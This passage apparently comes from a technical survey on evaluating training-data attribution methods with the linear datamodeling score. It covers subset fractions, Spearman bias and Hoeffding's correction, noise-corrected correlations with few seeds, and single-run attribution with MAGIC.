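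Results from Bae and colleagues indicate that the ranking of attribution methods can change when the removals are small and deliberate. With attribution scores averaged over ten models, SOURCE had the highest LDS at α = 0.5 on every task except CIFAR-10. They then took 100 CIFAR-10 test images that the network classified correctly, removed the training images that each method rated most helpful, and retrained. Removing SOURCE's choices caused more misclassifications than removing those of any other method. Besides removing fewer examples than the LDS does, this test uses only the highest scores and removes those examples together, so one can't attribute the reversal to α.

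These results suggest that the choice of α rarely changes which method is clearly better, at least for random removals of moderate size. There is the least evidence for the range between α = 0.9 and leave-one-out, which many users ask about.

### Which fraction to use

For comparing attribution methods in general, α = 0.5 is a sensible default. It gives the strongest signal if the output is roughly additive, and every example is missing from about half the subsets, so the evaluation tests all the attribution scores. Park and colleagues also used this fraction for their main results, and Vary and colleagues used it for their public retraining banks, so a linear datamodeling score computed at another fraction is hard to compare with theirs.

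The main objection to α = 0.5 is that few people want to know what would happen if they discarded half their data at random. They usually have a model trained on everything and want to know what would change if they removed some mislabelled examples, one source or one author's work. Influence functions also describe small changes around the full training set, and this fraction is far from where their derivation applies. TRAK's use of random halves might give it an advantage at α = 0.5. Bae and colleagues' stable rankings suggest that any advantage is modest, but they don't rule it out.

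An evaluator who cares about the model trained on all the data should therefore keep the evaluation at α = 0.5 and add a second at 0.75 or 0.9. The higher fraction needs more runs per subset and its own estimate of λ. If the methods rank in the same order at both fractions once noise is taken into account, the result at 0.5 is a good enough guide. Otherwise, the higher fraction is more relevant to modest random removals. Fine-tuned language models suit this check because their noise is low. With GPT-2 on WikiText-2, the estimated ceiling falls only from 0.96 to 0.91 as α rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

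A fraction of 0.1 or 0.2 makes sense for questions about broad categories of data, such as whether a network depends on many photographs of planes against the sky. It is also reasonable when the goal is to select a small training set from a large pool. Either way, the evaluator should first check that models trained on so little data can still do the task. A fraction of 0.2 would be hard to justify for the satellite images, where accuracy at α = 0.2 was less than half of its full-data value.

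No choice of α makes the LDS a direct test of removing one particular group. Ilyas and colleagues estimate that for about half of CIFAR-10's test images, removing about 200 well-chosen training images causes a misclassification. A random half of the data contains about 100 of any such 200, give or take seven, and a subset at α = 0.9 contains about 180, give or take four, so neither comes close to leaving out all 200. A direct test would remove the group, retrain, and compare the result with models trained on all the data. Ilyas and colleagues averaged 20 runs for each removal in their main experiments, because the noise in a single run noticeably weakened the correlation between predicted and actual effects.

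## Choosing how many subsets and queries to use

After fixing the subset fraction, the evaluator must choose the number of subsets, M, and the number of queries, Q. A score computed from a finite number of subsets can differ for two reasons from the value it would approach with unlimited subsets. The random draw of subsets can move the score up or down, and the sample Spearman correlation is biased toward zero. Extra queries reduce the first error, sometimes only slightly, but do not reduce the bias. Noise from training seeds is a separate problem.

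### Sampling variance

If a method's predictions for a query are unrelated to the retrained outputs, the sample Spearman correlation over M subsets has a variance of exactly 1/(M−1), so its standard error with 100 subsets is 0.10. The standard error is smaller when the predictions and outputs are correlated. For normally distributed pairs, a formula derived in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2010) gives a standard error with 100 subsets of 0.093 for a Spearman correlation of 0.29, 0.070 for 0.58 and 0.024 for 0.89.

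An error of 0.09 on one query is a third of TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-10, so a single query says little about a method. Averaging over queries helps. Let s be the standard error for one query and c the average correlation between the errors of two queries. The standard error of the LDS is then

s · √((1 + (Q − 1)c) / Q)

If the errors for different queries are uncorrelated, c is zero and averaging over 2,000 queries reduces the standard error from 0.093 to 0.002. But the queries share the same retrained models, which can make c positive. The standard error then never falls below s√c, however many queries the evaluator adds.

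The confidence intervals that Park and colleagues report suggest that c differs a lot between datasets. For TRAK on CIFAR-10, the 95% interval is ±0.004, almost exactly what unrelated errors would give. On QNLI, with the same number of subsets, the intervals are ±0.010 for TRAK, ±0.029 for TracIn and ±0.032 for datamodels fitted to 20,000 models. The last interval corresponds to a c of about 0.03, which makes 2,000 queries worth only about 33 independent ones. Cutting the queries to 100 would raise the standard error only from 0.016 to 0.019.

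It isn't clear why QNLI is so different. Having only two classes can't explain it, because CIFAR-2 also has two and its intervals are ±0.005 or narrower. Perhaps a fine-tuned BERT model shifts many of its answers together, for instance towards "yes", while the answers of networks trained from scratch on photographs vary more independently across photographs.

### Why the sample Spearman correlation is biased

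The bias involves another rank correlation, Kendall's, which compares subsets two at a time. It is the share of pairs that the predictions and outputs put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the earlier example with six subsets, 13 of the 15 pairs agree and two disagree, so Kendall's correlation is 11/15, or 0.73, compared with a Spearman correlation of 0.886.

Spearman's correlation can also be written in terms of comparisons. Kendall's correlation compares an observation with one other observation on both variables, whereas Spearman's compares it with one observation on the first variable and a different one on the second (Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß, 2025, *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*). Computing Spearman's correlation from sample ranks mixes the two kinds of comparison, which causes the bias.

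To see this, take subset i. Its rank is 1 plus the number of other subsets below it. Multiplying its rank among the predictions by its rank among the outputs therefore gives, besides some simpler terms, one term for every choice of j and k:

is j below i in the predictions, and is k below i in the outputs?

For (M−1)(M−2) of these terms, j and k are different subsets, and the chance that both answers are yes is (Spearman + 3)/12. For the other M−1 terms, j and k are the same subset, and the chance is (Kendall + 1)/4. (Here "Spearman" and "Kendall" mean the values with unlimited subsets.) The simpler terms add M on average, so the expected product of the two ranks is

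M + (M−1)(Kendall + 1)/4 + (M−1)(M−2)(Spearman + 3)/12

Putting this into the formula for the sample Spearman correlation gives

expected sample Spearman = ((M−2) · Spearman + 3 · Kendall) / (M+1)

and therefore

bias = 3 · (Kendall − Spearman) / (M+1)

On average, the sample value is a weighted mix of the two correlations. Kendall's has a weight of 60% with four subsets, 27% with ten and 3% with 100. With two subsets the weight is 100%, because both sample correlations are then either 1 or −1.

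For normally distributed pairs, Kendall's correlation is (2/π) · arcsin(Pearson), which is closer to zero than Spearman's. A Pearson correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.288 and a Kendall correlation of 0.194. For these values, the bias is −0.026 with ten subsets and −0.003 with 100. The table compares the bias with the standard errors for the same pair. The fourth column uses c = 0.03, estimated from the widest QNLI interval above.

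| Subsets | Standard error, one query | 2,000 queries, unrelated errors | 2,000 queries, c = 0.03 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.012 | 0.097 | −0.056 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.007 | 0.055 | −0.026 |
| 32 | 0.17 | 0.004 | 0.029 | −0.009 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.002 | 0.016 | −0.003 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.009 | −0.001 |

When the correlation is weak, Kendall's correlation is about two thirds of Spearman's, so the sample Spearman correlation over M subsets falls short of the true value by a proportion of about 1/(M+1) on average. The shortfall is 20% with four subsets, 9% with ten and 1% with 100.

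The bias doesn't depend on the number of queries, so averaging over more queries makes it a larger part of the remaining error. In this example, if the queries' errors are unrelated, the bias exceeds the standard error above about 150 queries with ten subsets, or about 1,100 with 100 subsets. With c = 0.03, the bias is smaller than the standard error at every M in the table.

The bias also makes it risky to compare scores based on different numbers of subsets. Suppose one method would score 0.30 with unlimited subsets and another 0.28. The better method would average about 0.273 on ten subsets, while the worse one would average about 0.277 on 100.

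### Hoeffding's unbiased estimator

Since the bias is a known mixture of two correlations, and the sample Kendall correlation is itself unbiased, the evaluator can subtract the unwanted part:

corrected Spearman = ((M+1) · sample Spearman − 3 · sample Kendall) / (M−2)

This needs at least three subsets and no further training. The extra computation is trivial because 100 subsets form 4,950 pairs, or about ten million comparisons over 2,000 queries. The estimator goes back to Hoeffding's 1948 paper *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, which studied statistics that average a function over all groups of a fixed size in a sample.

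Here the groups are triples of subsets, and the function equals +1 if the predictions and outputs agree on the order of at least two of the three pairs in a triple, and −1 otherwise. The corrected Spearman correlation is the average of this function over all triples, so it always lies between −1 and 1.

In the six-subset example, the formula gives (7 × 0.886 − 3 × 0.733)/4 = 1, even though the predictions rank two pairs of subsets in the wrong order. This happens because the two pairs have no subset in common, so no triple contains both. The corrected estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many draws of subsets, but for a single query it can be less accurate than the uncorrected one because it has higher variance. When there is no true correlation, the correction raises the standard error by 27% with four subsets, 10% with ten and 1% with 100.

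The correction assumes there are no ties. When there are, the usual treatment rescales the result, so the formula is no longer exactly unbiased.

### A test on CIFAR-10

Vary and colleagues tested the correction on their bank of CIFAR-10 networks, using 2,000 queries. They averaged each subset's outputs over all 40 seeds and kept one set of TRAK scores fixed. They drew between 4 and 128 of the 300 subsets, making 2,500 draws at each size, and compared the ordinary and corrected LDS from each draw with the ordinary LDS on all 300.

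With four subsets, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the corrected score was 3.2% of the full score. With 32 subsets, the corrected score was as accurate as the plain score with 96. Four subsets contain only four triples, so the corrected correlation for any one query must be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The average of 2,000 such values is accurate only if their errors mostly cancel, so c must be very small on CIFAR-10, which is consistent with the narrow intervals of Park and colleagues.

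When Vary and colleagues increased the number of queries from 1 to 1,000, the variance fell but the bias remained and came to make up most of the error. They also found similar gains for EK-FAC influence functions and SOURCE, and for a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using five seeds per subset.

The target in all these tests was the score on a fixed bank of 300 subsets, not the score with unlimited subsets. The formula they used was accordingly a variant of Hoeffding's, which aims at the ordinary Spearman correlation on the bank:

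(298 · corrected Spearman + 3 · sample Kendall) / 301

The target keeps the bias of a 300-subset score, which is only about 0.3% of its value. The comparison misses a larger source of error, the chance selection of the 300 subsets. If those subsets happened to give TRAK too high a score, small draws from them would reproduce that score and count as accurate. A draw of 96 subsets also contains almost a third of the target's subsets, which makes its random error about 17% smaller than with 96 new ones. An evaluator who trains on four new subsets should expect an error slightly larger than 3.2%.

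Four subsets also meant training 160 networks, because each subset had 40 seeds. With fewer seeds, noise would lower the correlations, and the same random error would be a larger share of the score. This correction has been tested on its own only for networks trained from scratch. If c is 0.03, as it may be for some methods on QNLI, the standard error with four subsets is about 0.1, so the score would be unusable even after removing a bias of 0.056.

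### How many subsets and queries are enough

Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 models are enough, which is 20 to 100 subsets if each subset has five models. The bias is then 5% of the score with 20 subsets and 1% with 100, and Hoeffding's estimator can remove it.

Their range is reasonable for CIFAR-10, where even 20 subsets would give a standard error of about 0.005 with 2,000 queries. The lower end is optimistic for a dataset like QNLI. With c = 0.03, 20 subsets would give a standard error of nearly 0.04, too large to separate the reported QNLI scores of 0.416 for TRAK and 0.344 for datamodels.

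A sensible default is therefore 100 subsets, with the correction applied whenever there are fewer than about 50. Four or ten subsets may suffice when the outputs vary almost independently across queries, but a sample that small can't show whether they do. An evaluator with a new dataset could start with 30 to 50 subsets, estimate the standard error, and decide how many to add, given that the error shrinks as 1/√M. If the standard error were 0.010 with 50 subsets, reducing it to 0.005 would take 200 in total. It is best to fix the final number at that point, because adding subsets until one method appears to win makes false winners more likely.

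Running the retrained models on one more query takes very little compute, but the attribution method may limit how many queries are practical. A few hundred are usually worth using even when c is large, because the average score depends on which queries are sampled. If the true correlations of individual queries had a standard deviation of 0.15, the choice of queries alone would give the average a standard error of 0.015 with 100 random queries and 0.003 with 2,000.

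The benchmarks in *dattri* are smaller than the protocol of Park and colleagues, computing the LDS with 50 models trained on random halves of the data and between 178 and 500 queries. The standard error is about 0.14 for a single query and at best about 0.006 for 500 queries, so two separately computed scores that differ by 0.01 are indistinguishable at this scale.

### What a bootstrap over subsets covers

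The bootstrap described earlier accounts for the random choice of subsets. It also accounts for the random part of the training noise, because each subset keeps its own retrained outputs. It treats the queries and the attribution scores as fixed.

The bootstrap repeats the finite-subset bias rather than correcting it. Each resample draws M subsets with replacement from the original M, so its Spearman correlation falls below the original score by about as much as the original score falls below the true value. For TRAK's score of 0.271 on CIFAR-10, each gap is about 0.003. An interval made from the middle 95% of the resampled scores would run from about 0.264 to 0.272, just missing the 0.274 that the score would approach with more subsets. This tiny discrepancy matters only because the interval is narrow. A simple remedy is to build the interval around the corrected score, using the standard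 deviation of the resampled scores to set its width.

The bootstrap is unreliable with very few subsets. Four subsets allow only 35 different resamples, and one draw in 64 consists of a single subset repeated four times, so its correlation is undefined. A four-subset score can be accurate, but the evaluator has no good way to show this from those four subsets.

As an alternative for single correlations, Pohle and colleagues offer a standard error that is based on how much each observation contributes to the estimate and doesn't assume normality. To use it for an LDS, the evaluator would first average each subset's contributions over all the queries, then compute the variance of those averages across subsets. Computing a standard error for each query and dividing by √Q would leave out the errors that the queries share.

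### Comparing two methods on the same subsets

Evaluators usually want to know which of two methods is better, and for this they need the standard error of the difference between the scores. Suppose that both scores have standard error s, and that over repeated draws of subsets they have correlation r. The standard error of the difference is

s · √(2(1 − r))

When two methods' scores each have standard error s, the uncertainty in the difference between them depends on r, the correlation between their errors. If each method has its own subsets, r is zero and the difference is less certain than either score. Using the same subsets and retrained models for both methods usually makes r positive, which reduces the standard error of the difference. At r = 0.9, it is 0.45s.

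Suppose two methods score 0.37 and 0.34, each with a standard error of 0.016. On separate subsets, the difference of 0.03 would have a standard error of 0.023 and could easily be due to chance. On shared subsets with r = 0.9, the standard error of the difference would be 0.007 and the difference would be convincing. Getting the same precision from separate subsets would take ten times as many subsets for each method.

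The gain depends on how similar the methods are. Two variants of influence functions may give nearly the same predictions, in which case r is high and even a small improvement is detectable. For a good method and one whose predictions are close to random, r may be near zero, but such methods are easy to tell apart anyway.

Bootstrapping the difference between the scores gives this standard error directly. Both methods must also use the same queries. Park and colleagues tested influence functions on far fewer queries than they used for TRAK, so a fair comparison would use TRAK's results on only those queries.

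An ordinary paired t-test over the 2,000 queries is not a substitute, because it treats the queries' differences as independent and so misses the error they share through the retrained models. If the errors in those differences had an average correlation of 0.03, the variance of the mean difference from the draw of subsets would be about 60 times what it would be if the errors were independent. A t-test could then give a tiny p-value for a difference that another 100 subsets would reverse.

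## Dividing retrainings between subsets and seeds, and correcting for noise

An evaluator who can run N retrainings has to divide them among M subsets with R seeds each, so that M × R = N. Using more seeds per subset reduces the noise that pulls the score towards zero, but leaves fewer subsets for estimating the correlation. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) keeps the 100 × 5 division of Park and colleagues for image generators trained on CIFAR. Bae and colleagues also used 100 subsets but trained as many models on each as their compute allowed, from five for language tasks to 100 for small regression tasks, because several methods scored higher with more seeds. The attenuation formula predicts this rise even when the attribution scores stay the same.

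Vary and colleagues show that two seeds per subset can be enough. The evaluator uses them to estimate the noise variance, corrects the correlation for it, and uses the rest of the budget for more subsets.

### The best division with plain averaging

Suppose the evaluator makes no correction and simply correlates a method's predictions with the average of R outputs per subset. For a single query, Vary and colleagues prove that the root-mean-square error of the Pearson correlation is at most a constant times

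√(R/N) + λ/R

where λ is the noise-to-signal ratio and the target is the correlation with the expected output. The first term is the sampling error, which shrinks as 1/√M, and M is N/R. The second is the attenuation, since the factor 1/√(1 + λ/R) falls short of 1 by at most λ/(2R).

Raising R increases the first term and reduces the second. The sum is smallest when R is proportional to λ^(2/3)·N^(1/3). The error then falls only as N^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many retrainings, spread over four times as many subsets with twice as many seeds each.

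The bound gives proportions rather than an actual number of seeds. For normally distributed pairs with a weak correlation r, the sampling variance is about R/N and the attenuation about rλ/(2R), so the squared error is smallest at

R ≈ (r²λ²N/2)^(1/3)

With 500 retrainings, a correlation of 0.30 and the median λ of each dataset, this gives about six seeds for CIFAR-10, one or two for WikiText-2 and one for QNLI. The usual five seeds are therefore reasonable for a single CIFAR-10 query but wasteful for QNLI.

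But an LDS averages over many queries, which reduces the sampling error without reducing the attenuation. If the errors of 2,000 CIFAR-10 queries were unrelated, the 100 × 5 design would have a sampling error of about 0.002, but attenuation would still lower the score by 0.07. With plain averaging, an evaluator with many queries should therefore use more seeds than the single-query formula gives.

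### The noise-corrected correlation

The correction of Vary and colleagues treats each query separately and needs at least two retrained outputs per subset:

1. As for the noise ceiling, estimate the noise variance, σ_ε², within subsets, and subtract σ_ε²/R from the variance of the averaged outputs to get the signal variance, σ_F².
2. Compute the variance of the predictions, σ_g², and their covariance with the averaged outputs.
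3. If σ_F² or σ_g² is zero or negative, return 0.
4. Otherwise, divide the covariance by σ_g·σ_F, and replace any result beyond −1 or 1 with that limit.

An ordinary Pearson correlation omits the subtraction in step 1. The noise doesn't need to be equally large on every subset, because only its average variance matters.

Take the earlier example with six subsets and give each one two made-up training runs.

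| Subset | Prediction | Two outputs | Average | Sample variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 4 | 2.5, 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| {1, 3} | 2 | 1.2, 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| {1, 4} | 3 | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.08 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | −0.2, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| {2, 4} | 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| {3, 4} | −1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

The last column averages 0.30, which is the noise variance. The averages have a variance of 0.468, and subtracting 0.30/2 leaves a signal variance of 0.318. The predictions have a variance of 3.5 and a covariance of 0.96 with the averages. The ordinary Pearson correlation is 0.96/√(3.5 × 0.468) = 0.75, and the corrected one is 0.96/√(3.5 × 0.318) = 0.91.

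### Why two seeds are enough

With two seeds per subset, half the squared difference between the two outputs is an unbiased but very rough estimate of the noise variance on that subset. The algorithm averages these estimates over all the subsets. With normal noise and 250 subsets, the average has a relative standard error of about 9%.

The other quantities in the calculation are also averages over subsets, so their errors all shrink as 1/√M. The corrected correlation has no attenuation term left for extra seeds to reduce. With R fixed at two, M is N/2, so the error of the corrected correlation falls as N^(−1/2). Vary and colleagues prove this rate for any fixed R of at least two. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many retrainings, compared with eight times for plain averaging.

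For a weak correlation, the standard error of the corrected value is about √((R + λ)/N), so the best R is the smallest that allows a variance estimate. The table compares ways of dividing 500 retrainings for one query, assuming normal distributions, a true correlation of 0.30 and CIFAR-10's median λ of 3.43.

| Subsets × seeds | Plain score, on average | Standard error, plain | Standard error, corrected |
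|---|---|---|---|
| 500 × 1 | 0.14 | 0.04 | – |
| 250 × 2 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 100 × 5 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 50 × 10 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 25 × 20 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The corrected score averages about 0.30 in every row where it exists. Its standard error is larger than the plain score's because dividing by a number below 1 magnifies the sampling error along with the correlation. The correction therefore reduces total error only slightly for one query. The plain 100 × 5 score has a total error of 0.12, including its shortfall, and the corrected 250 × 2 score has a total error of 0.10. If the scores were averaged over 2,000 queries with unrelated errors, the total errors would be 0.07 and 0.002.

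With the noise correction, 250 subsets with 2 seeds each give a smaller standard error than 100 subsets with 5 seeds each, by 15% at CIFAR-10's noise level and 35% at QNLI's. Without the correction, the 250-subset design is worse for an average over many CIFAR-10 queries because its scores are 0.12 too low.

### Reconstructing a five-seed score

A corrected score isn't comparable to a published score that still contains training noise. Schumacker relays the same warning about corrected correlations in general in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*. To make a comparison, the evaluator can predict the score that the conventional protocol would have given.

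Averaging two runs leaves noise with variance σ_ε²/2, and averaging five leaves σ_ε²/5. To estimate a five-seed score from two seeds, the evaluator subtracts only the difference, 0.3·σ_ε², from the variance of the averages. In the small example, this leaves 0.468 − 0.09 = 0.378, and the correlation is 0.96/√(3.5 × 0.378) = 0.83. Dividing the noise-free value of 0.91 by √(1 + λ/5), with λ = 0.30/0.318, gives the same result. The evaluator then converts each query's correlation to Spearman (0.82 here) and averages over queries.

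Reconstruction is also more stable than full correction, because it keeps the denominator further from zero. For a query with λ = 30 and two seeds, the signal is only 6% of the variance of the averages. Full correction subtracts the other 94%, while reconstructing the five-seed score leaves 44% of the variance.

### Tests on three banks of retrained models

Vary and colleagues tested both procedures on the same banks they used to measure λ. These had 40 seeds per subset for CIFAR-10 and 20 for QNLI and WikiText-2. They used 2,000 queries each for CIFAR-10 and QNLI, and 481 for WikiText-2. In each repetition, they set aside some seeds to compute a reference score on all the subsets and drew smaller samples from the remaining seeds.

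The first test estimated the noise-free score of EK-FAC influence functions computed from one model. On CIFAR-10, it used 20 seeds for the reference and compared plain averages of 5, 10 or 20 seeds with corrected scores from two or five. The corrected scores kept improving as the number of subsets grew, after the plain averages had levelled off. Correcting from two seeds left much less bias than averaging 20. On QNLI and WikiText-2, plain averages are less attenuated, so the choice of subsets made up more of the error.

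The reference scores are also corrected, but at 20 seeds the correction is only 8% for the median CIFAR-10 query, so a mistake in it could not explain the results.

These tests combine the noise correction with Hoeffding's correction for a finite number of subsets. Vary and colleagues average the Hoeffding-corrected Spearman correlations over queries and convert the average to the Pearson scale. They then multiply it by the ratio of the noise-corrected average Pearson correlation to the ordinary one, and convert the result back to the Spearman scale. For example, if the Spearman average were 0.174, the noise-corrected Pearson average 0.30 and the ordinary Pearson average 0.18, the result would be 0.29. The combined estimate is not guaranteed to be unbiased, although each correction works well separately.

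The second test concerned the conventional five-seed score. As the reference, they used the average score of 40 random groups of five held-out seeds. For several attribution methods, they then compared plain five-seed averaging, with up to 500 retrainings, to reconstruction from two seeds, with up to 200. Plain averaging needed 2.1 to 5.2 times as many retrainings as reconstruction to reach the same error, usually 0.01. On WikiText-2, it needed 2.3 to 3.3 times as many.

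For a given number of subsets, using two seeds instead of five can reduce the number of retrainings by at most a factor of 2.5, so larger reductions must have other causes. One is probably that reconstruction starts from Pearson correlations, which have a smaller finite-subset bias than the Spearman correlations in the plain score. Another is that the subsets come from a fixed bank. With 200 retrainings on CIFAR-10, reconstruction uses 100 of the 300 subsets behind the reference score and plain averaging uses 40, so the reconstructed score shares more data with the reference. An evaluator who trains on new subsets and already applies Hoeffding's correction should expect a reduction of 2.5 times or less.

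Neuroscientists have found the same advantage in having few repeats. *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model* (Pospisil and Bair, 2021) applies a similar subtraction to recordings of neurons that respond to repeated images. In recordings from visual area V4, two repeats were enough to estimate the noise-free fit correctly on average, whereas in one recording the uncorrected fit was still rising after six.

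### Very noisy queries

Estimates of the signal variance can be negative, a problem that Thompson (1962) wrote frequently limits the usefulness of methods of this type. *Measured or Real* (Li and Ni, 2026) gives the exact probability of a negative estimate for normally distributed data. For an LDS, it is the probability that an F-distributed variable with M(R − 1) and M − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds 1 + R/λ.

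For the median CIFAR-10 query and two seeds, this chance is 25% with ten subsets and negligible with 250. For a query with λ = 30, it is still about 30% with 250 subsets. Dividing the same 500 retrainings into 100 subsets with five seeds each would lower it to about one in six, as mentioned earlier, so very noisy queries are a reason to use more seeds. The algorithm assigns a correlation of zero to any query with a negative estimate, which lowers the average score. If such queries were left out, the average would describe only the remaining queries.

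A small positive estimate can cause a larger error. If the true signal variance is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.001, the correction makes the correlation ten times too large. Li and Ni prove that the expected squared error is infinite if the corrected correlation is not capped, even when the correlation and the noise are estimated from separate seeds. The chance that the estimate falls below a tiny value t shrinks in proportion to t, but the squared correction grows as 1/t, so its average diverges. They study correlations between two noisy measurements, while in an LDS only the retrained outputs need correcting. The argument still applies because it requires only one estimate near zero.

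This problem also occurs in practice. Li and Ni correlated two measures of how difficult training images are, within each of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. With two seeds, the textbook correction gave correlations below −1 or above 1 in 70 of the classes. Replacing such values with −1 or 1 keeps the error finite but pushes estimates to the extremes. In a simulation with 50 units, three repeats and λ = 12 for both measurements, the mean squared error was 0.52 with the correction limited in this way and 0.12 with no correction.

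In their experiments, Vary and colleagues use a different safeguard. They never let the corrected variance fall below a quarter of the observed variance, so the correction can at most double a correlation. Doubling is too little when λ/R is above 3, meaning λ above 6 with two seeds or above 15 with five. With λ = 30 and two seeds, the right factor is 4, so a query's score would be about half its true value. The floor can also apply by chance to less noisy queries. For the median CIFAR-10 query with two seeds, this would happen about 9% of the time with 250 subsets and 27% with 50.

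Li and Ni propose correcting only when a significance test shows that the signal is above zero, and then dividing by an upper confidence bound to avoid correcting too much. In their simulations with 500 units, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With high noise and at most 50 units, the signal was not significant in 84% to 94% of runs, so the method returned the uncorrected correlation. The rule is sensible for a single correlation but less attractive for an LDS, because the average would mix corrected and uncorrected queries in proportions that depend on the budget.

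A simpler option is to exclude very noisy queries by a fixed rule. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* discards neurons for which the image explains less than 15% of the variance in single responses. The same threshold for an LDS would exclude queries with λ above 5.7, close to the point where the floor becomes too restrictive with two seeds. The rule uses only the retrained outputs, so it doesn't directly favour any attribution method. The evaluator should still choose the rule before seeing the scores and state how many queries it removes, since the result no longer covers every query.

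### Shared seeds and non-normal outputs

Using the same seeds for every subset inflates the noise estimate, as it does for the noise ceiling, so the algorithm subtracts too much. Suppose the signal variance is 1, the noise that differs between subsets has variance 0.4, and the shift that a seed causes equally in all subsets has variance 1. With two seeds, the averages have a variance of 1.2, and the algorithm subtracts 1.4/2, leaving an estimated signal variance of 0.5 instead of 1. A true correlation of 0.30 would be estimated as 0.42.

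First subtracting each seed's average removes this shift, but shared seeds may still make the outputs for different subsets depend on one another, and the proofs of the error bounds require these outputs to be independent. A new evaluation should use fresh seeds for every subset.

The noise correction doesn't assume normal distributions, although heavy tails make its variance estimates less precise. Converting the corrected Pearson correlation to a Spearman correlation assumes that predictions and outputs are jointly normal. Averaging over more seeds did not make them jointly normal on WikiText-2 or QNLI, but the resulting errors were small. Excluding the difference expected from a finite number of normal observations, the conversion error was at most 0.004 on WikiText-2 and 0.0014 on the other two datasets. An evaluator who finds a larger discrepancy can report the corrected Pearson correlation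 without converting it.

### Spending a given budget

For an evaluator with a few hundred retrainings, a sensible order of decisions is:

1. Decide whether the main result is the noise-free score or a five-seed score for comparison with earlier work. The same models can supply both, but the five-seed score tolerates noisier queries.
2. Train two models on each of about 50 subsets, with fresh seeds throughout, and estimate λ for every query. These models all count towards the final evaluation.
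3. If λ is below about 6 for most queries, keep two seeds. Otherwise, add seeds until λ/R is below 3 for most of them, or report the reconstructed five-seed score. A typical λ of 30 would take ten seeds per subset.
4. Spend the remaining retrainings on new subsets.
5. Apply both corrections, and use the bootstrap for the confidence interval, resampling whole subsets and estimating the noise again each time. Resampling the runs within each subset is unsafe; when Pospisil and Bair resampled repeats in this way, nearly all their intervals lay below the true value.
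6. Publish the plain score next to the corrected one, with M, R, the median λ and the share of queries that reached the variance floor.

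## Predicting one training run or the average over runs

The usual LDS tests how well an attribution method predicts the expected output, which is the average over new training seeds. Someone with one particular model may instead want to know what that model would have output if the same training run, with the same initial parameters and batches, had left out some examples. The right answers to these two questions differ, so a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

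Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, use the term "single-model attribution" for predicting the outcome of a particular run. If the evaluator fixes the initialization, the data order and every other random choice, the variation between seeds disappears, and perfect prediction becomes possible in principle.

### What fixing the seed changes

Write the output of a run with seed r on subset S as

f(S, r) = F(S) + a(r) + b(S, r)

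where a(r) is a shift that the seed causes equally on every subset, so it cancels in the correlation, and b(S, r) is the part of its effect that varies with the subset. When every retraining uses a new seed, b(S, r) is noise, and it lowers the ceiling as described earlier. When every retraining uses the same seed, b(S, r) is a fixed function of the subset. Repeating the run gives the same value, so a method can predict it, and the ceiling from seed noise no longer applies.

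The two targets can differ substantially. If a(r) is small, the correlation between F and the output of a typical single run is about 1/√(1 + λ), or 0.48 for the median CIFAR-10 query at α = 0.5. A perfect predictor of either the average or a single run would then score about 0.48 on the other. A perfect predictor of one run would score only 1/(1 + λ), or 0.23, on a different run.

To keep the randomness the same across runs, the evaluator has to reuse the seed and exclude examples by setting their loss weights to zero, as Bergson's trainer does, because deleting them would change the batches. Rounding on graphics processors can still vary between runs. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, count this as an error that affects even the retrained "ground truth", and found it small relative to the total error in their experiments. An evaluator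 can check by training twice on a few subsets with the same seed. If the repeats differ by much compared with the differences between subsets, the single-run target has a noise ceiling too.

### MAGIC

The attribution method MAGIC multiplies each training example's loss by a weight, normally 1, and computes the exact derivative of the model's output on the query with respect to every weight. This derivative, taken through the whole training run, is called a metagradient. Working backwards from the last training step, the algorithm loads each step's saved parameters and batch, adds that step's contribution to the weights' derivatives, and computes the output's derivative with respect to the parameters one step earlier. The predicted effect of removing a group is minus the sum of its members' derivatives, so MAGIC is additive and the LDS applies to it directly.

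Ilyas and Engstrom tested it on three tasks:

- ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, with 50 test images as queries.
- GPT-2 fine-tuned on 4,608 chunks of Wikipedia text, with 50 queries.
- Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned on about 300,000 instruction examples through a small set of added parameters, with 32 exam questions as queries.

With a random 1% of the training data removed (α = 0.99), MAGIC scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10, while existing methods reached about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, MAGIC scored 0.97 and existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predicted losses were also close to the true losses in absolute size, which the LDS doesn't measure. The predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were so far off in scale that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same axes.

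A score of 0.96 would be impossible on CIFAR-10 at this fraction if each subset had one run with a fresh seed, because even a perfect predictor of the expected output would score only about 0.11 under the scaling of λ with α given earlier. The comparison with other methods is also somewhat unfair to TRAK, which averages over several models and so discards much of what is specific to one run.

MAGIC's scores can fall as more data is removed, because a derivative at the full training set describes only small changes. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, measured this using 500 queries and 300 retrainings for each fraction removed, with all other randomness fixed. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC's average score over ten seeds was 0.909 with 1% of the data removed and 0.778 with 5% removed. For a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048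 passages from simple stories, the corresponding scores were 0.995 and 0.996. These results are weak evidence about MAGIC's scores at α = 0.5, where half the data is removed.

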